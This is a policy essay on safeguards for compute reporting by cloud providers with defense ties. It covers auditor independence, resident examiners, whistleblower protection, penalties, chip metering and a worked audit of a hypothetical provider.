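Comparing raw refusal rates could mislead. Suppose a provider acts on 90 percent of strong warnings and 20 percent of weak ones, whoever the customer is. It receives 40 warnings about defense customers, of which 10 are strong, and acts on 15 of them, or 38 percent. It receives 400 about other customers, of which 240 are strong, and acts on 248, or 62 percent. The provider looks lenient toward the military even though it applied the same rule to everyone. Researchers would have to grade the strength of each warning, preferably without knowing who the customer was, before comparing the decisions.

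Researchers would also have to separate the effect of defense business from that of ownership. If a provider is lenient with a developer that it partly owns and that works for the Pentagon, either tie could explain the leniency. A useful comparison needs developers with both ties, only one, and neither.

The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a provider acts on 80 percent of warnings about ordinary customers but only 60 percent of equally strong warnings about defense customers. Researchers would need about 80 cases from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No provider is likely to see 80 undeclared frontier training runs by defense customers. Common decisions, such as whether to ask a new customer for more documents, would provide far more data. However, a provider might treat all customers equally when requesting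 documents and still favor the Pentagon in decisions about large training runs.

Researchers could also compare providers' decisions at different stages of a contract competition. If the worry is right, g should be highest while the Pentagon is choosing its suppliers. The study could look at how the hyperscalers bidding for JWCC's successor treated similar customers before the bids, while awaiting the decision and after the awards. Smaller cloud companies, which could not bid, would be the control group. If only the bidders became stricter with customers officials disliked, or more patient with defense contractors, and the change faded after the awards, the pattern would be hard to explain except by the competition for the contract.

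A regulator could also test providers directly. Researchers on housing discrimination send landlords pairs of applicants who differ mainly in race and compare the responses. A regulator could send a provider two applications for the same number of chips, with the same gaps in the ownership records, but mention a Pentagon contract in only one. This would work for the identity check, because inventing an application costs little. It would be too expensive for training runs on ten thousand chips, so the regulator would have to examine the few real cases of that size one at a time, including the messages between the compliance office and the federal sales team.

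The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers should begin to produce some of these records. They will be more useful for detecting excessive strictness than leniency, because an American contractor working for the Pentagon would rarely trigger a warning under that rule.

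## Building safeguards into the scheme

The scheme's designers can do little about a hyperscaler's defense business, but they can decide how much the scheme relies on the hyperscaler's judgment and who checks that judgment.

### Who receives the reports

If cloud providers had to report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the national security agencies would have a good case for receiving the reports. They have cleared staff and secure computers, and they could compare a report about a company in Singapore with intelligence on its owners. But they also rent chips from these providers, so the Pentagon could learn of a violation by its own contractor and keep quiet, just as the CIA did not tell the Federal Reserve what it knew about BCCI.

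Nearly every federal agency buys cloud services, so finding one that buys none would be hard. A more realistic choice is an agency that doesn't answer to the defense secretary or the intelligence chiefs and could change its own cloud supplier without much trouble. The Commerce Department, which Egan and Heim chose, roughly fits. But it also promotes American exports, and it took months to blacklist Megaspeed after other departments asked it to.

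Classified runs need a separate recipient. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons plants, because the Energy Department both ran the plants and judged their safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small civilian agency whose staff have security clearances and inspect the plants. The board can't fine anyone or close a plant. It makes recommendations, and the energy secretary has to accept or reject them publicly. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to sites and documents, and Congress strengthened the board's rights the next year.

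A similar board could receive reports from classified cloud regions. Each report would need only the chip-hours, the estimated FLOP and a code for the customer. The United States already trusts civilian inspectors with secrets about warheads, which is a precedent for sharing these figures even if an intelligence agency objects that they are sensitive.

### How much to leave to the provider's staff

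Staff who have discretion to clear up false alarms can also use it to favor a customer. Fixing the peak speed and utilization by law would remove most of the discretion from the FLOP estimate. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so the provider could report any customer billed for more than that without estimating anything. Some customers would be reported by mistake because they had spent the hours on many small models. That error is tolerable if being reported implies no wrongdoing and the customer can attach an explanation.

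Stopping a run does more damage, so a mechanical rule is less suitable. The provider could be allowed to suspend a run for three days, after which service would resume unless the regulator ordered a longer stop. This would give the provider time to act in an emergency but wouldn't let it keep a run stopped for long on its own authority. The regulator may be under political pressure too, so its order should be in writing and open to challenge in court.

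### Who picks and pays the auditor

Someone outside the provider has to check its figures, but the usual arrangement is poor because it gives the checker a reason to stay on good terms with the provider. To sell cloud services to federal agencies, for example, a provider normally hires and pays an accredited assessor to test its security.

The best evidence on how to change this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but a proper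 audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
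- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the rechecks found 59 percent. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

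Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent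 of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The result on honesty matters most for a compute scheme. But the researchers tested the four changes as a package, so a designer who adopts only central payment shouldn't expect an 80 percent improvement. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own, though that comparison was not randomized.

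Random assignment may also work less well for hyperscalers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few firms can interpret a large cloud's usage records, and many of those work with the hyperscalers or the Pentagon. Choosing at random among three firms that all want Amazon's business would achieve little. Rechecks are easier to copy, because anyone with the raw bills can redo a FLOP estimate. If an auditor falsifies ten estimates and a second team redoes a random 20 percent of all the estimates, there is an 89 percent chance that the team will redo at least one of the false ones.

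Research funds paid for the Gujarat audits, so the experiment did not test a levy on the regulated firms, which a compute scheme would probably use. A levy can make a regulator financially dependent on the firms it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised American savings banks until 2011, was funded by their fees, and 12 to 15 percent of its revenue came from Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008. Lenders could also choose this regulator over another, as Countrywide did in 2007. With four hyperscalers, each might pay a quarter of a compute regulator's budget. Congress should therefore set the levy by law and give providers no choice of regulator.

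### Examiners who work inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year depends on what the provider has written down. The largest American banks also have resident examiners, government supervisors who work on site all year and can ask about a decision while people still remember it.

But on-site examiners can miss activity in offices where none of them work. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. About a hundred federal examiners worked at the bank, but reportedly none in that office. A compute examiner based at a cloud provider's headquarters could similarly miss activity in a classified region.

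Working so closely with a bank can also affect an examiner's judgment. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. Two years later the New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra says her managers pressed her to change the finding and then dismissed her for refusing. The New York Fed says it dismissed her for poor performance, and a court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds. In her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, examiners discuss how to avoid antagonizing the bank.

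A 2004 law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they have examined until a year after they leave the regulator. Regulators also rotate lead examiners among banks. Both rules make sense for compute, though an examiner rotated to another hyperscaler may need months to understand its systems.

#### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI developers started similar arrangements voluntarily in 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the six employees to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall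 into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no fee, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR then published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic: the models the company had in July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

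Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose the existence of redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside organizations, on more restrictive terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the four groups can read the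 company's internal messages, a critic said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The limits on publication matter most for a compute scheme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under the same terms, an examiner at a cloud provider might hear from a compliance officer that the federal sales manager asked for more time for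 a Pentagon contractor. If the provider declined to confirm the conversation, the examiner would need independent proof, such as an email, to publish what she had heard.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The paper predates METR's November findings, which show that an invited evaluator can contradict its host. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

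Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science of AI risk is too young to give auditors many clear claims to verify, so she would prefer companies to publish their evidence. Compute reporting has less of this problem because chip-hours and dates are definite. A regulator could publish how many runs each provider reported and how long customers had to explain them, without naming any customer.

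No hyperscaler is publicly known to have let outside examiners check how it handles its customers' training runs. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI study those companies' own models, so their work would not show whether Amazon or Microsoft had overlooked a customer's run. A compute scheme would have to create the examiners' role by law, with government pay, a right to interview anyone in private, and access the provider can't withdraw. Anthropic aims to publish ideas by mid-December 2026 on how governments could help fund such evaluators and keep them independent, according to EconoTimes.

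### Disclosing defense work and separating the sales team

American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. The hyperscalers' defense business is far below that level. A compute scheme could require each provider to report its yearly defense and intelligence revenue to the regulator, as a share of both the company's total revenue and its federal unit's revenue. The regulator could publish a range, such as 1 to 2 percent. A total covering a dozen agencies would reveal little about any of them, though a small provider with one secret customer would need to report confidentially.

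Disclosure helps auditors decide where to look, but it may not improve anyone's behavior. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who had not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning.

Separating the sales team from compliance is more direct. Ten investment banks accepted a similar separation in 2003, when they settled charges that their analysts had praised companies to win business for their banking colleagues. The settlement barred the banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue and restricted contact between analysts and bankers. A later study by Ohad Kadan and colleagues found that after the settlement, analysts stopped favoring their banks' clients with optimistic recommendations but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic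 ones.

At a cloud provider, the head of compliance could report to a committee of the board and receive no bonus tied to sales. Federal sales staff could submit facts about a customer in writing but take no part in the decision. Compliance staff would then know less about the customers, and they would need their own colleague with a security clearance inside the classified region. Separating compliance from sales also wouldn't have solved the problem Microsoft reportedly had in Israel, where some employees were loyal to the military from having served in it.

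### Protecting customers and whistleblowers

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give users a statement of reasons when they suspend service over illegal content or a breach of terms. A compute scheme could require the same within a day of any suspension and let the customer appeal to a panel outside the company. If the panel found no violation, the provider would restore the customer's access to its chips and extend the contract by the time lost.

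Reports based only on size don't need the secrecy of a bank's suspicious activity reports, because every customer knows the threshold. A provider could still report a suspicion confidentially, as long as it told the customer about the report when it stopped the service.

Informal requests from officials are harder to deal with. The rules could require the provider to log every request to drop or spare a customer, ask for a legal order, and send the log to the regulator and to Congress. The hyperscalers already publish counts of government demands for customers' data, so publishing counts of these requests too would be a small step. Officials might stop putting requests in writing, but a provider that had to log calls would have a good excuse to refuse.

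Insiders supplied much of the evidence about Danske Bank and Unit 8200. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A compute regulator could do the same, which would help an engineer who risks losing a well-paid job. Rewards could also attract weak tips, so the regulator would need staff to sort them. The law should void any contract that forbids employees from reporting violations.

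California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious risks, but it doesn't cover companies that only rent out chips. For classified work, a 1998 federal law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to Congress, but an unreported training run may not qualify. The compute law should state that an unreported training run is an urgent concern and name the official who may receive the report.

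### Penalties the government can afford to use

Because the military depends on the hyperscalers' classified regions, the regulator needs penalties that leave them running.

| Penalty | What would make it usable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine set as a share of cloud revenue | No service stops | A very large fine encourages needless refusals |
| Ban on new customers for very large training runs | Existing customers and military systems continue | Compute becomes scarcer for everyone else |
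| Loss of bonuses for the managers responsible | It affects only individuals | The company can raise their salaries later |
| Exclusion from new defense contracts | Old contracts continue | The Pentagon has fewer bidders |

A fine of 1 percent of Amazon's yearly cloud revenue would be about $1.6 billion, compared with the $134,523 Amazon paid in its 2020 sanctions case. The ban on new customers, which resembles the cap on TD Bank's assets, may be the best of the four penalties because it costs the provider more the faster its market grows.

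To avoid a last-minute argument like the one over the consequences of penalizing HSBC, the law could require the Pentagon to file a yearly plan stating which penalties against each supplier it could tolerate and how long it would need to move each system off that supplier. If the Pentagon later claimed that a fine would endanger operations, the regulator could point to the plan.

The law also needs to penalize providers for cutting off a customer who has broken no rule. Otherwise, every increase in the fine for missing a violation gives providers more reason to refuse customers they are unsure about.

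### Relying less on the provider

Developers know more about their own training runs than any provider does, and the EU already requires them to report. If providers had to report as well, regulators could check the two sets of figures against each other. If a developer declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but its cloud bill implied 2 × 10²⁵, the regulator could ask why. To hide a run, both companies would have to give false figures that matched. This protection is weak when the provider owns part of the developer, and disappears when the provider trains its own model.

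Chip makers could report where their chips go. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide registry that would track chips through the supply chain. It could reveal an undeclared data center, but not what its chips were computing. The registry would also depend on sales records, which proved unreliable in Megaspeed's case.

A meter inside the chip would remove some of the need for this trust. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner because they were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. A sturdier design adds 10,000 security blocks to each chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks stop the chip from working once it has used up its allowance.

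Nobody has shown a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years, so hardware from a program that began in January 2027 would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari doesn't expect chips to resist every attack and would accept hardware that reveals tampering, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

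A chip that needs an allowance to run depends on whoever grants it. If that were the US government, an official could cut off a customer without persuading Amazon. A meter that only counts operations would be safer in this respect, but someone else would have to enforce any limits.

An international body could judge how a provider treats a Pentagon contractor without being part of the US government. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates as models. The nuclear precedent is discouraging for defense work, because the five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors and exclude their military sites. Chemical weapons inspectors enter military sites, but under a treaty that bans the weapons altogether, and few governments want to ban military AI. An international body might be more useful for hearing appeals from foreign customers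 who think a provider cut them off for political reasons.

All of these alternatives leave work for the provider, at least until chips contain reliable meters, so the provider still needs an audit.

### Auditing an invented hyperscaler

Calder Cloud, a hypothetical company, earns $80 billion a year, $1.2 billion of it from defense and intelligence customers. By law it must report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It must assume 40 percent utilization unless it has measured a lower figure, and customers have ten days to answer its questions. The regulator chooses the audit firm and pays it from a levy. Some of the firm's auditors hold top-secret clearances.

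The auditors first ask for these records:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Bills for all chips, including internal and classified use | Runs that Calder never counted |
| Chip purchases and electricity bills | More chips than Calder declared |
| Each FLOP estimate, its inputs and who entered them | Low figures near the threshold |
| Warnings, questions and customers' answers | Extra time for some customers |
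| Refusals and suspensions | Decisions without a published rule |
| Contacts with officials | Requests without a legal order |
| Bonus plans and reporting lines | Sales staff with power over compliance |

They copy the bills directly from the billing system, because a summary from the compliance office could leave something out.

*Are any chip-hours missing?* Calder ran the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for all 8,760 hours of the year, or 1,752 million chip-hours. Its purchases and electricity bills confirm this. Customers' bills account for 1,200 million chip-hours, Calder's own research for 300 million, and idle or broken chips for 170 million. The other 82 million would be enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The auditors with security clearances found them in the classified region, whose bills the federal unit keeps on a separate system. If Calder had kept these auditors out, it would have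 failed the audit whatever the rest of the audit found.

To check whether the estimates are honest, the auditors look for figures just below the limit, as they did in Gujarat. Calder estimated that 18 runs used between 75 and 100 percent of the threshold. That proves little, since customers may stay below it on purpose. But when the auditors recalculate, they find that seven of the 18 are over it. One customer used 9 million chip-hours. An engineer had entered 30 percent utilization without measuring it, which gave 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The required 40 percent gives 1.3 × 10²⁵. Defense customers had six of the 18 runs but five of the seven errors. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of at least five landing on defense customers would be about 1 in 80.

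To check whether defense customers get more time to answer warnings, the auditors pair eight warnings about defense customers with eight equally serious warnings about others. Colleagues who can't see the customers' names judge how serious each warning is. The defense customer had longer to answer in seven of the eight pairs. If both groups were treated alike, chance would produce at least seven such pairs about 3.5 percent of the time. Secret work may take longer to explain, so the auditors also read the messages. In two cases, a federal sales manager had asked the compliance office to wait until the Pentagon had awarded a contract.

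Calder refused or suspended 40 customers during the year, and may have done so in three cases to please an official. In 36 cases, the file cites a published rule that fits the facts. The other four files give only "risk" as the reason, and in three of those cases an official had telephoned in the two weeks before the decision. All three customers were foreign universities renting fewer than 500 chips.

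The auditors then choose 30 employees at random from compliance and federal sales and interview them without a company lawyer present. They ask who set the 30 percent figure and whether anyone objected. If the engineer copied an old default, Calder can correct the seven reports and fix the software. If the sales manager suggested the figure, the regulator has evidence of deliberate favoritism and can fine Calder or bar it from taking new customers for very large runs. The three universities get their service back unless Calder can cite a rule they broke.

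Before the regulator acts, a second firm repeats a random fifth of the first firm's calculations, including some for runs that the first firm cleared.
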